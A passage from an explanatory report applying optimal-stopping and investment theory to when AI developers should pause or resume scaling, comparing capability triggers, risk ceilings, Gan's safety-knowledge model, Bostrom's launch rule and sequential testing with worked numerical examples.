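If β is 2, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

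Thijssen (2013), in *An Easy-To-Use Toolkit for Solving Optimal Stopping Problems*, points out that this method assumes the solution is a trigger, which is "hardly ever established explicitly". He compares this to finding where a curve is flat without checking that the point is a maximum. When the reward for stopping rises with the state, he proposes checking that the value of waiting curves upwards more sharply than that reward. If it does, the trigger is unique and no other stopping rule does better.

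*Threshold Strategies in Optimal Stopping Problem for Diffusion Processes and Free-Boundary Problem* (2013) gives one set of conditions for a threshold to be the best of all thresholds and another for it to be the best of all stopping rules. A company that compares possible trigger levels and picks the best one hasn't shown that no other kind of stopping rule would do better.

### A dangerous stretch

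Looking only one step ahead can give the wrong answer if the danger ends. Suppose every step after level 7 is safe, up to a final level of 20, which is worth 30. At level 6, one more step is still worth 15.81 and stopping is worth 16, so a developer that looks only one step ahead will stop. But continuing to level 20 is worth 0.93 × 30 = 27.9, so stopping at level 6 is a bad mistake. From level 0, the whole climb is worth 22.5, compared with 12.9 for stopping at level 6.

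Looking two steps ahead would have been enough here, since 0.93 × 18 is 16.74. In general, no fixed number of steps is enough. Ferguson describes an estimation problem in which looking one or two steps ahead favours taking no observations. A better plan is to take one observation and then, depending on the result, either stop or take forty more.

Scaling now involves a dangerous stretch that the developer has to cross once, instead of a danger that keeps rising. A bad next step is good evidence that later steps are bad too when danger keeps rising, but in a dangerous stretch the next step can be the worst one left.

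The case for continuing through a dangerous period depends heavily on how safe the later steps are. If each step after level 7 carried a 4 percent risk instead of none, the best plan for continuing past level 6 would be worth about 16.8, and the developer should still continue. At 5 percent, it would be worth just under 16, and the developer should again stop at level 6. Nobody can estimate the risk of a model several generations away to within one percentage point, so an argument for continuing needs very strong evidence about the risk of those later steps.

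Even with the safe far side, the best rule is a threshold, "stop at level 20". In this example, capability only rises, one level at a time, and nothing else changes, so every rule amounts to picking one stopping level. The fact that the best rule is a threshold is therefore a weak reason to favour triggers, because a rule with a badly chosen level would be a threshold too.

A threshold rule is no longer optimal if the stretch is deadlier and developers can skip levels. Suppose the step from level 6 to level 7 is fatal half the time and everything after it is safe. At level 6, going on is worth 15 and stopping is worth 16, so a developer should stop. But if an unexpectedly large advance takes a developer safely from level 5 to level 8, going on is worth 30 and stopping is worth 18, so the developer should go on. A rule with a single trigger level can't have developers stop at level 6 but go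 on from level 8.

A similar gap can appear when the state moves at random, even if a higher state is always better. In *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) studied a firm that can build either a small plant or a large one while the price of its product moves at random. Dixit had earlier proposed that the firm should build whichever plant is worth more once the price rises above a certain level. Décamps et al. showed that this rule can be wrong. If the small plant is the more valuable option at low prices, the firm should build it in one range of prices, wait in a higher range, and build the large plant in a still higher range.

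Suppose, with invented numbers, that at price p the small plant is worth p − 2 and the large one 2p − 6. At a price of 4, both are worth 2. If the price is equally likely to move to 3 or 5, the better plant will be worth 1 or 4, an average of 2.5. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces that value by more than a fifth. In the basic model, this gap, the range of prices at which the firm waits rather than building either plant, disappears when prices are volatile enough, because the firm then never builds the small plant. If the firm can upgrade later, the gap can persist even at very high volatility.

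An AI developer could be in a similar position if it had two reasonable places to stop, such as a set of narrow tools and a much more capable general system. If the two looked about equally good, it might do best to wait for more evidence, even though it would stop at once if either were the only option.

### Four conditions for a fixed capability trigger

A fixed capability trigger is optimal if four conditions all hold. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a trigger could still be optimal without them, but that would require a separate argument.

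| Condition | What it means | What may replace the fixed trigger if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One state variable | Capability alone captures everything that bears on future risks and benefits | A boundary that depends on several variables |
| Single crossing | Going on is better below some level, and stopping is better at every level above it | Several stopping zones with gaps between them |
| Stable conditions | Values and risks depend on capability and not on the date | A trigger that moves with time |
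| Final stopping | Once the developer stops, it never has to decide again | Separate rules for pausing and resuming |

*Optimal stopping* (Mahajan, 2024) proves that a threshold rule is optimal for problems with a last stage if the states can be ranked from low to high, the advantage of waiting one more stage falls as the state rises, and a higher state at one stage makes higher states more likely at the next. The threshold can differ between stages.

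### Does capability tell the whole story?

AI scaling fails the first condition fairly clearly. Two developers whose models score the same on a capability index can pose very different risks if one has better security, monitors its models better or uses them more cautiously. The index's most important omission is safety knowledge, because it changes how hazardous a given level of capability is. Once the state includes safety knowledge, the boundary between continuing and stopping is a curve, and the capability level at which a developer should stop depends on how much it knows about safety.

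Capability is also hard to rank. One model may be better at advising an attacker and another at automating AI research, without either being simply more capable than the other. OpenAI's framework deals with this by setting separate levels in three risk areas. Separate triggers work well if the danger in each area has little to do with the others, but badly if abilities combine. For instance, moderate skill at both hacking and long independent projects might be more dangerous than high skill at either one alone, and a model with both could stay under every trigger.

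The best stopping rule might depend on a variable other than capability. In Ferguson's proofreading problem, an editor pays for each reading of a manuscript and for each misprint that remains. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, and each reading has the same chance of catching each remaining misprint, the best rule is to fix the number of readings in advance, regardless of how many misprints turn up. With 100 misprints expected, a 50 percent chance of catching each one, and readings that cost as much as two missed misprints, the right number is five. Ferguson notes that the same problem applies to how long to test software for bugs. A developer deciding how much to test a model before release might likewise do better with a fixed number of test rounds than with a rule based on the results.

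The condition comes closest to holding for narrow misuse, such as a model giving a novice advice on weapons. The danger there depends mostly on how good the advice is, and safeguards and attackers probably change slowly enough to treat as fixed for a while. The condition is much further from holding for AI systems that help build their successors, where the risk depends on how the developer uses the model, how closely the developer monitors it, and how much of the research people still do.

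### Does the danger keep rising?

It is less clear whether AI scaling has a single crossing, and this is probably the most important question in judging whether a fixed trigger makes sense. There is reason to expect danger to rise with capability, since a more capable system can do more damage if it goes wrong and its work is harder to check. If the benefits of each generation grow more slowly than the danger, the problem resembles the original climb, and a trigger is a good rule.

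The argument for a dangerous stretch is that capable AI might also do much of the work to make later AI safe, by finding security flaws, testing other models and speeding up alignment research. The riskiest period would then be when models are strong enough to cause a catastrophe but not yet good or trustworthy enough to help prevent one. Neither argument is conclusive. The second also depends on safety work keeping up, so it is an argument that capability is the wrong state variable.

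Uneven benefits could also violate the single-crossing condition. If several generations bring little gain and the next brings a large one, a developer using the one-step comparison may stop just before the generation that would have justified the risk.

*Parameter dependent optimal thresholds, indifference levels and inverse optimal stopping problems* (2013) studies families of stopping problems that differ in one parameter. Threshold stopping may be optimal for every value of the parameter, for some values, or for none. A capability trigger that is optimal under one set of assumptions may therefore be the wrong kind of rule under another. Anyone defending such a trigger should vary the assumptions about later risks and benefits, and check both whether stopping remains right above the trigger and whether the best trigger level changes.

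### Deadlines and other changes over time

A threshold stays fixed only if the decision-maker faces the same problem whenever she reaches a given state. The house seller's threshold is constant because, after she refuses an offer, she faces the same problem as before.

With a deadline, the threshold can change over time. In Mahajan's example, an investor holds an option to buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. At each date, the investor should use the option if the share price is above a threshold. This threshold falls or stays the same as the deadline approaches, because the investor has less reason to hold out for a higher price when fewer days remain.

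In the climb with a dangerous stretch, the best rule also depends on the time left. Suppose the developer can take one step a month, and all development must stop on a fixed date. At level 6 with k months left, where k is at most 14, stopping is worth 16 and continuing until the deadline is worth 0.93 × (16 + k). With one month left, continuing is worth 15.81, so the developer should stop. With two months left, it is worth 16.74, so the developer should continue. With at least two months left, the developer should therefore stop only at level 20. With one month left, it should also stop at level 6 but still take the last safe step from any level between 7 and 19, so no single trigger level gives the right rule. If the step out of level 6 carried a 30 percent risk instead of 7 percent, it would be worth taking only with at least seven months left.

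In the original climb, where danger keeps rising, a deadline doesn't change when the developer should stop. The proof holds for any last stage, so the developer should stop at level 6 whether it has three months left or thirty. A deadline matters only when the reason to continue is more than one step ahead.

That exception is less common when the state can fall as well as rise. *Stopping Spikes, Continuation Bays and Other Features of Optimal Stopping with Finite-Time* (De Angelis, 2020) studies states that move continuously and at random up to a deadline. Under mild conditions, the stopping boundary keeps moving as time passes, even if the reward for stopping in a given state never changes. Capability rarely falls, but a developer's lead over its competitors can grow or shrink.

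An AI developer could face a deadline because a law takes effect on a known date or because a competitor is about to catch up. For example, Anthropic's duty to delay while ahead ends when it loses its lead, so the value of delaying depends on how long the lead will last, which a capability level does not show.

Competition can also change which variable the threshold should be set on. In another of Mahajan's examples, a firm must decide when to launch a product. Waiting lowers its production costs but gives competitors time to enter the market. The best rule is to launch once the number of competitors reaches a threshold, which may differ by date.

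More gradual changes have a similar effect. Chips become cheaper, attackers learn, and other institutions become more or less able to cope. A trigger level that was right in 2023 could be too high or too low three years later, even if the capability measure still works perfectly. The obvious answer is to revise the level regularly, though this gives a developer room to raise it.

### Is stopping final?

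In the burglar and house-selling problems, stopping is final. A pause commitment usually has a release condition, so a developer that stops will have to decide later whether to start again, and the value of pausing includes the value of that later decision. In related investment problems, the solution often has two triggers. Décamps and colleagues cite Dixit's model of a firm that can enter and leave an industry, in which the price that makes entry worthwhile is higher than the price that makes the firm leave. The permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closer to a final stop because it has no release condition, although a later Congress could repeal it.

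A developer that stops alone also doesn't end the process, because its competitors can continue to higher levels. The value of stopping at level n therefore depends on what they do next. The example's figure of 10 + n fits a pause that binds every frontier developer better than one that binds a single company.

Even a permanent stop by everyone might not be safe. The example includes step hazard but not the state hazard of the models already in use. If that state hazard is 1 percent a month at the stopping level and nobody ever reduces it, a catastrophe is certain eventually and would come after 100 months on average. The value of a permanent stop therefore depends on whether the state hazard at that level is close to zero or can be reduced after the stop.

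## Should the trigger depend on safety progress as well as capability?

Most pause commitments include a condition for resuming, and that condition can't depend on capability alone. Capability doesn't change during a full pause, so a developer that looked only at capability would stop at the trigger level and never start again. In most of the commitments described so far, safety has to improve before the developer can resume. But if enough safety knowledge justifies resuming at a given capability level, a developer that already had that knowledge would have had no reason to stop there. The trigger therefore has to be a curve instead of a single level, so that the capability level at which a developer must pause depends on its safety knowledge.

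### Separate levels for pausing and resuming

Economists use the term "switching problem" for a decision about when to stop an activity and when to restart it. *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (Brennan and Schwartz, 1985) considers a copper mine whose owner can close it when copper is cheap, pay to maintain it, reopen it when the price recovers, or abandon it for good. Because closing and reopening both cost money, the best decision depends on both the price and whether the mine is currently open.

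The earlier example of a firm with separate trigger prices for entering and leaving an industry comes from Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). The firm should enter only at a price above its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leave only at a price below its running cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. Suppose the firm makes one unit a year at a running cost of 10, entry costs 20, exit costs 10, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The entry trigger is then above 11 and the exit trigger below 9.5. At a price of 10, the firm stays where it is, whether in or out of the market. Dixit calls this effect hysteresis and finds it significant even when the costs of entry and exit are small.

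To pause, an AI developer has to break up training teams, move its chips to other work, and perhaps negotiate with regulators and competitors. If it resumed as soon as its risk fell back to the level that triggered the pause, it might have to pause again within weeks. This is an argument for letting it resume only when its risk is clearly below that level. The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling instead releases a company as soon as its risk is back under the limit.

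The size and direction of the gap are less certain. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that a firm running a research project with an unpredictable outcome may abandon the project while expected profits are still positive, whereas Dixit's firm keeps operating at a loss. The general case for separate levels is good, but the right distance between them depends on the details of the problem.

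In Dixit's model, the price moves regardless of what the firm does. Safety knowledge is different because the developer produces it, and one purpose of a pause is to produce more. Choosing where to stop and restart therefore requires a model of how research increases protection.

### Gan's model of safety knowledge

The hazard formula given earlier left out safety research. Gan adds it by multiplying both sources of hazard by the same factor:

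hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

As before, h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability, and F is capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan measures by the protection it provides. S starts at 0. Every hazard falls to half its original level at S = 0.69, 37 percent at S = 1, and 14 percent at S = 2. In the baseline, knowledge never goes out of date, so what researchers learn from today's model protects just as well against much stronger ones.

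Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where an AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, Gan assumes that moving from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.

The developer normally uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, which adds 0.086 to S each month and so removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all of its compute into safety research would multiply safety compute by 20 but learning by only about 2.7, because extra compute has diminishing returns and half of the usual learning comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying deployed models.

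The AI Futures Project judged that a good regime of outside risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represented that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, and chose 8.3 percent as the rate of learning because it gives the pause that effect. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so the dates and percentages that follow illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

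### From a level to a curve

Suppose the combined hazard from three leading companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, the ceiling in Gan's scenario. A paused developer has no step hazard, so its hazard is h(F) × e^(−S). State hazard without any safety knowledge is 0.00235 a month at the start of the climb and 2.82 at the end, a 1,200-fold rise. The simplest way to fill in the levels between is to assume that it grows by the same percentage with each step in capability:

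h(F) = 0.00235 × 1200^F

Setting h(F) × e^(−S) equal to 0.0492 and solving for F gives the highest capability that the ceiling permits:

F = (3.04 + S) / 7.09

Here 3.04 is the natural logarithm of 0.0492/0.00235, and 7.09 is the natural logarithm of 1,200. Each unit of safety knowledge raises the permitted capability by 0.14.

Assuming that state hazard grows evenly is a simplification. Gan's own function rises faster early in the climb, so it permits less. The table shows both versions. The last column adds step hazard, which equals state hazard at full speed in this scenario.

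| Safety knowledge (S) | Hazard remaining | Highest capability when paused, even growth | Highest capability when paused, Gan's function | Highest capability at full speed, Gan's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

With safety knowledge S = 1, for example, a developer can advance at full speed up to a capability of 0.34. Between 0.34 and 0.44 it can still advance, but more and more slowly, and at 0.44 it has to stop until S rises. A developer that starts with no safety knowledge and goes at full speed reaches the ceiling for full speed after 13.1 months, when its capability is 0.35 and S is 1.13.

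A single trigger level could be far too low or far too high. A trigger at 0.29 suits a developer with no safety knowledge, but it would stop a developer with S = 2 less than halfway to 0.61, the level the ceiling allows it. If the trigger were set at 0.61 instead, the developer with no safety knowledge would reach a hazard of 0.36 a month, which is more than seven times the ceiling and means a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month.

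The curve also gives the release condition. Suppose a developer has paused at a capability of 0.44 with S = 1, and its next model would have a capability of 0.61. Ignoring the step hazard of training that model, the developer needs one more unit of S. If it moves its capability-research compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual and needs about 5.4 months. With safety research at its usual level, it needs 11.6 months. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed and needs about 23 months. A fixed six-month pause would be long enough only in the first case.

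Nobody can measure S directly. A regulator could estimate the hazard instead, but then the rule is a risk ceiling, and the curve is that ceiling expressed in terms of capability and knowledge. A cruder substitute is to list the safety results that a developer must have at each capability level, roughly as Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels did. This replaces the curve with a series of steps. It is much easier to check, but it is only as good as the listed controls are at removing the hazard.

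### What is another month of pausing worth?

The curve shows what a given ceiling permits. It doesn't show whether pausing is the best thing to do, because a developer might reduce the total danger by pausing well before it reaches the ceiling, or by not pausing at all. Gan has a separate test for this, based on three quantities:

- m, the safety knowledge that the developer gains in a month of pausing
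- A, the total hazard still ahead on the planned path
- w, the monthly hazard of standing still, which is h(F) × e^(−S)

A short pause of d months adds w × d of hazard, because the current model stays in use. It also adds m × d of safety knowledge, which multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−md). For a short pause that is close to 1 − md, so the saving is about m × A × d. Dividing by d gives the net value of a month:

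mA − w

A month's pause is worthwhile when this is positive. At the start of the climb, with safety research at its usual level, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the value is 0.117. In a longer pause, w falls as knowledge accumulates, and each extra month has less hazard left to remove. Gan allows for this by counting a 12-month pause as 7.48 effective months. That pause lowers total hazard by 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875, which corresponds to the assumed drop in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

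The value of pausing falls as the climb continues and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the hazard ahead has shrunk by only about a third, to 0.93, but the hazard of standing still has risen more than thirtyfold, to about 0.08 a month. How long a pause stays worthwhile depends on what the developer does with its compute.

| During the pause | Speed of learning | Value of a month at the start | Month when the value turns negative | Capability in that month |
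|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | 14.8 | 0.48 |
| Safety research continues as usual | 1 | 0.117 | 15.9 | 0.59 |
| Capability-research compute moves to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | 16.7 | 0.70 |

In Gan's baseline, a pause does the most good while models are weak. Above a capability of about 0.6 it usually does harm, because a very dangerous model already exists while the developer waits. This is almost the reverse of a capability trigger, which starts a pause once models become capable enough.

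The second half of that result depends on three assumptions. One is that a paused developer keeps its strongest model running. If it could switch back to an older one, w would fall and a late pause might well be worthwhile again. The formal model doesn't include this option, although it is probably what a developer should do if it discovers that its newest system is dangerous. A developer that had stayed below the ceiling would never be in this position, since 0.08 a month is well above it.

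Another assumption is that the danger ends when capability stops rising, because an AI at that level, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued, A would be larger throughout, and knowledge gained late would protect everything that came after. Gan finds that late delays are worthwhile in that case.

The formula also assumes that, after the pause, the developer climbs at the pace it would have kept without one, but it would probably have more chips by then. Gan works out a case in which compute keeps growing during a 12-month pause and safety research achieves nothing. A pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer then climbs faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. This result depends on step hazard being proportional to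 speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit or even make the pause harmful, which is the usual worry about overhangs.

### When a later pause is better

The baseline makes two more assumptions that favour an early pause: safety research is equally productive at every capability level, and its results stay useful as capability increases. Neither is very plausible. Researchers can probably learn more from a strong model than from a weak one, and some methods that work on weak models will fail on stronger ones.

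Gan relaxes both assumptions. In one variation, safety research becomes three times as productive as capability rises from its lowest to its highest level, and in another, half of any knowledge is lost over the same range. The pause lasts 12 months, during which compute for capability research is moved to safety, and the chance of catastrophe without a pause is always 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge kept over the whole climb | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, pausing at once | Chance of catastrophe, pausing at the best time |
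|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripled productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, because knowledge gained early still protects the whole climb. Knowledge loss alone moves the best start by two months and barely changes the risk. A later pause is clearly better only when both apply, and the best start is then month 9.2. That is halfway through the climb by date but only 18 percent of the way by capability, since most of the capability arrives in the last few months.

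Even in that case, choosing the best month instead of pausing at once lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, whereas pausing at all lowers it by 45 or more. If these numbers are roughly right, a developer that can't decide on the best trigger level loses little by stopping somewhat early. Stopping late is a more serious mistake, because the value of the pause eventually turns negative.

A risk ceiling can push the pause later still. With tripled productivity, half of the knowledge lost and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard under the ceiling throughout. By month 15.8 the developer is about to break the ceiling, and if it pauses before month 13.5, it loses too much of what it learns before it reaches the most dangerous models. Capability in that window runs from about 0.38 to 0.57, so a trigger at an intermediate level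 makes sense in this case. Staying under the ceiling means cutting the chance of catastrophe by 43 points instead of 48. Under Gan's main ceiling of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this type keeps the hazard low enough, whenever it starts.

### Bostrom's launch rule

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch a system that could either kill everyone or greatly extend human life. His basic model yields a threshold based on risk rather than capability.

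Before the launch, people die of ordinary causes at a rate of m₀ a year. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, so people can expect to live another 1/m₁ years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The probability of failure, p, falls at a rate r as safety work continues.

Now compare launching today with launching slightly later. The delay lowers the probability of failure at a rate of r × p, which saves that share of the long lives after launch. It also means that people die at rate m₀ before the launch and lose the 1 − p chance of such a life. They do get to live through the delay itself, which adds a small term, m₁, when everything is measured in units of a long life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

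r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

Rearranging this gives the rule: launch as soon as the probability of failure falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom's trade-off has the same form as Gan's, with the speed of learning times the danger ahead on one side and the hazard of waiting on the other. In Gan's model, that hazard comes from the AI already in use, while in Bostrom's it comes from old age, disease and accidents.

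Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, because people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He sets m₁ at 1/1400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, assuming superintelligence would make it possible to stop ageing. The table applies the rule to a system with a 50 percent chance of failure today. In the last two columns, each future year of life is worth 3 percent less than the one before, which changes the denominator to m₀ + r + 0.03.

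| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Launch when risk falls to | Wait | With discounting, launch when risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |

The optimal wait is short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and also when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. Without discounting, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when safety work cuts the risk by between 7 and 8 percent a year. The level of risk above which a developer should wait also depends on the speed of safety work, so knowing the risk exactly isn't enough to decide whether to launch. At a risk of 15 percent, for example, a developer should wait if it is learning quickly but go ahead if it is learning slowly.

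The top row is a good reason to be cautious about these numbers. Without discounting, the rule implies launching at once despite a 50 percent chance of killing everybody, but with a modest discount rate it implies waiting 29 years.

The answer also depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations to later work. Nearly all of these people will die within a century even without a risky launch, so he compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On this view, the only loss from human extinction is the remaining lives of the people it kills, and many people would reject that way of counting.

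An earlier model that Bostrom cites, Damon Binder's from 2021, instead maximises the probability that humanity as a whole survives. The hazard of waiting is extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which has a yearly chance of m. The chance of success at a given time is the chance that humanity has survived until then, times 1 − p. It is highest when p has fallen to m/(m + r).

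The formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but m is much smaller than the ordinary death rate. If m is 0.1 percent a year and safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the cut-off is about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent in Bostrom's model. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the wait is 38 years instead of 9.4. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction would have a cut-off of about 9 percent, so it might launch too early from everyone else's point of view.

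### Bostrom's case for pausing late

So far the rate of safety progress has been constant. Bostrom argues that it would jump once researchers had the actual system to study. In what he calls Phase 1, before the system exists, they have to work with weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Phase 2 begins once the system exists. In its first weeks or months, researchers can test the system itself, put controls on it and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year, drop back to the Phase 1 rate for several years as the easier problems run out, and finally become very slow.

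To see how this affects the launch rule, suppose the risk is 50 percent when the system is finished. Safety work then cuts it at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, 50 percent a year for the next twelve months, and 10 percent a year after that.

| Time since the system was finished | Risk | Cut-off at the current rate of progress | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1% | Wait |
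| 3 months | 28% | 3% | Wait |
| 15 months | 14% | 19% | Launch |

The developer launches after 15 months because learning has slowed, which raises the cut-off above the current risk. A release condition based on a fixed level of risk would not adjust for that slowdown. A 5 percent limit, for instance, would delay the launch by nearly ten more years.

In many of the scenarios Bostrom computes, the best pause comes right after the system is built and lasts months or a few years. In some of them, speeding up the earlier work is even worthwhile, because the productive period then starts sooner. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These results assume that the risk at each moment is known, but he also models a version in which developers have to learn it from tests.

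He sees further reasons not to pause early. If a pause comes before there is much to learn, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. A long pause at any stage also prolongs exposure to the AI already in use. If systems just short of the final one make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, the later pause should be shorter too. In the basic formula with 10 percent yearly progress, doubling the death rate before launch raises the cut-off from 19 to 32 percent and shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 4.3.

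The best time to pause is at the start of the climb in Gan's baseline but near the end in Bostrom's model, even though the two use nearly the same trade-off. Gan and Bostrom disagree partly about when safety research is most productive. Gan responded to Bostrom's argument with a variation in which productivity rises, but this moved the best start for a pause by nine months at most, so there must be another reason for the disagreement.

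The other reason is that the two models place the danger at different stages. In Bostrom's model, a catastrophe can happen only at launch. Building and studying the system are safe, so the developer can take its time once the system is built. He accepts that a real launch would probably be gradual, but expects the same considerations to apply. In Gan's model, training each stronger system is dangerous, and so is operating it. By the time the final system exists, nearly all the step hazard has passed and the hazard of waiting is at its highest.

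Bostrom's argument supports finishing the system and then delaying its use, so a commitment to stop training fits it poorly. A training trigger set below the finished system's capability level would keep researchers from the system they could learn the most from. His advice depends on the developer being able to keep the finished system contained while people study it. If the developer can't, the pause has to come before the training run, and researchers will have to learn as much as they can about safety from weaker models.

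## What happens when the danger level is unknown and must be learned?

Gan's model and the basic version of Bostrom's assume that the developer knows how dangerous each system is. A real developer has to infer the danger from test results, small incidents and the time that has passed without a disaster. It can act only on what it believes, so the state in its stopping problem becomes the probability it assigns to the danger, rather than the true danger.

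Bayes' rule, the formula for updating such a probability, is simplest to use with odds. A 50 percent probability of danger means odds of 1 to 1. If dangerous models fail a certain test 80 percent of the time and safe models fail it 20 percent of the time, each fail multiplies the odds of danger by 4 and each pass divides them by 4. Starting from 1 to 1, two passes and one fail, in any order, give odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 percent. As long as the results are independent, the current odds summarize the whole test history in one number.

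The best rules put thresholds on the probability of danger, p. Suppose releasing a safe model gains 1 and releasing a dangerous one loses 99. Release then has an expected value of 1 − 100p, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 1 percent. For given stakes, continuing always gets worse as p rises, though not necessarily as capability rises, as the example of the dangerous stretch showed. A belief threshold therefore meets the single-crossing condition almost automatically. A risk ceiling is a threshold of this kind. Anthropic set roughly the same kind in 2024 when it required staff to make a case that a model was still far from each capability threshold.

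### Wald's sequential test

A developer can usually gather more evidence before it decides. The standard model of this choice is Wald's sequential test, in which an observer wants to know which of two hypotheses is true and each observation uses resources. After each observation, the observer either accepts a hypothesis or observes again. The best rule sets two thresholds for the probability of danger. The observer accepts "safe" below the lower threshold, accepts "dangerous" above the upper one, and tests again in between. Testing stops near certainty because one more result would be too unlikely to change the decision to justify the resources it uses.

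This example applies the test above to a model with an initial 50 percent probability of being dangerous. It uses invented losses of 100 for releasing a dangerous model, 20 for shelving a safe one, and 1 for each test.

| Fails minus passes | Probability of danger | Expected loss, deciding now | Expected loss, testing again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 | Release |
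| −2 | 5.9% | 5.9 | 3.3 | Test |
| −1 | 20% | 16.0 | 4.9 | Test |
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 5.2 | Test |
| +1 | 80% | 4.0 | 3.5 | Test |
| +2 | 94% | 1.2 | 2.1 | Shelve |

The developer needs three more passes than fails to release the model, but only two more fails than passes to shelve it, because releasing a dangerous model is the worse mistake. This rule takes just under four tests on average, and its expected loss is 5.2. The best plan with a fixed number of tests uses four, but its expected loss is 7.2, because the developer sometimes keeps testing after the answer is clear and sometimes stops before it is.

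Capability matters to this rule only as evidence of danger. Two models with the same capability score can fall on opposite sides of a threshold if one has a better test record. However, Wald's observer knows exactly how often the test is wrong, and nobody knows that for capability tests.

The observer also risks only the cost of the test, whereas a developer that learns where the danger begins by building stronger models may pass that point in the process.

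### An unknown tipping point

Suppose danger begins at an unknown capability level, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A developer that crosses it loses everything, and a developer that stops safely at level x has something worth x. The chance of reaching x safely is 1 − x/100, so a plan to stop there has an expected value of

x × (1 − x/100).

This is highest at x = 50, where it equals 25.

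Once the developer has reached 40 safely, it knows that the danger level lies between 40 and 100. Continuing to 50 then has an expected value of 50 × 50/60, or 41.7, compared with 40 for stopping. At 50, the next level would bring a gain of 1 and a 2 percent chance of losing 50, so the two balance. The best stopping level is 50 whether the developer works it out at the start or as it scales.

A fixed capability trigger is therefore optimal here, even though the developer doesn't know the danger level. A developer that has survived to level s believes the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere between s and 100. Its capability determines its belief, so a threshold on its belief is also a threshold on its capability.

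Again, a rule can be optimal without being safe, since half of all developers that follow this one end in catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth −60 instead of 0, the best stopping level falls to 20, and at −100 or worse the developer should never start. The best stopping level also depends on the developer's initial belief about the danger level. If the developer in the first version believes it could be anywhere up to 200, the developer should stop at 100.

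The result also assumes that the developer notices at once if it crosses the danger level, and that it learns nothing except by climbing. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, studied the same structure in environmental economics. In his example, several users pump fresh water from a reservoir that seawater will ruin if the water falls below an unknown level. Each increase in pumping reveals whether the new rate is safe, but not how close the danger is. He found that a single owner should increase the rate once, if at all, and then keep it there permanently, because reaching a given rate in one large step carries the same total risk as reaching it in many small ones and brings the benefits sooner.

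This goes against a common argument for scaling gradually. Small steps do reduce the harm if the damage depends on how far past the danger level the developer goes. If the danger level lies somewhere below 50, a single jump to 50 overshoots it by 25 on average, while steps of 5 overshoot it by only 2.5. In the climate model of Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014), the policymaker learns over many periods by watching how the climate responds, and the possibility of a tipping point lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Diekert gives two reasons why the learning is spread out. One is that smaller steps reduce the overshoot, and the other is that an economy can't change its capital stock all at once, so it has to take smaller steps whether or not they are safer.

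The economists Tsur and Zemel showed in the 1990s that the best policy can also depend on where the decision-maker starts. In the capability example, a developer that has already reached 60 safely should stay there. If crossing the danger threshold would already have had noticeable effects, the developer knows that 60 is safe, and a trigger that made it retreat to 50 would give up value without improving safety. The rule is therefore to stop at 50, or at the current level if that is higher.

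### Harm that appears late

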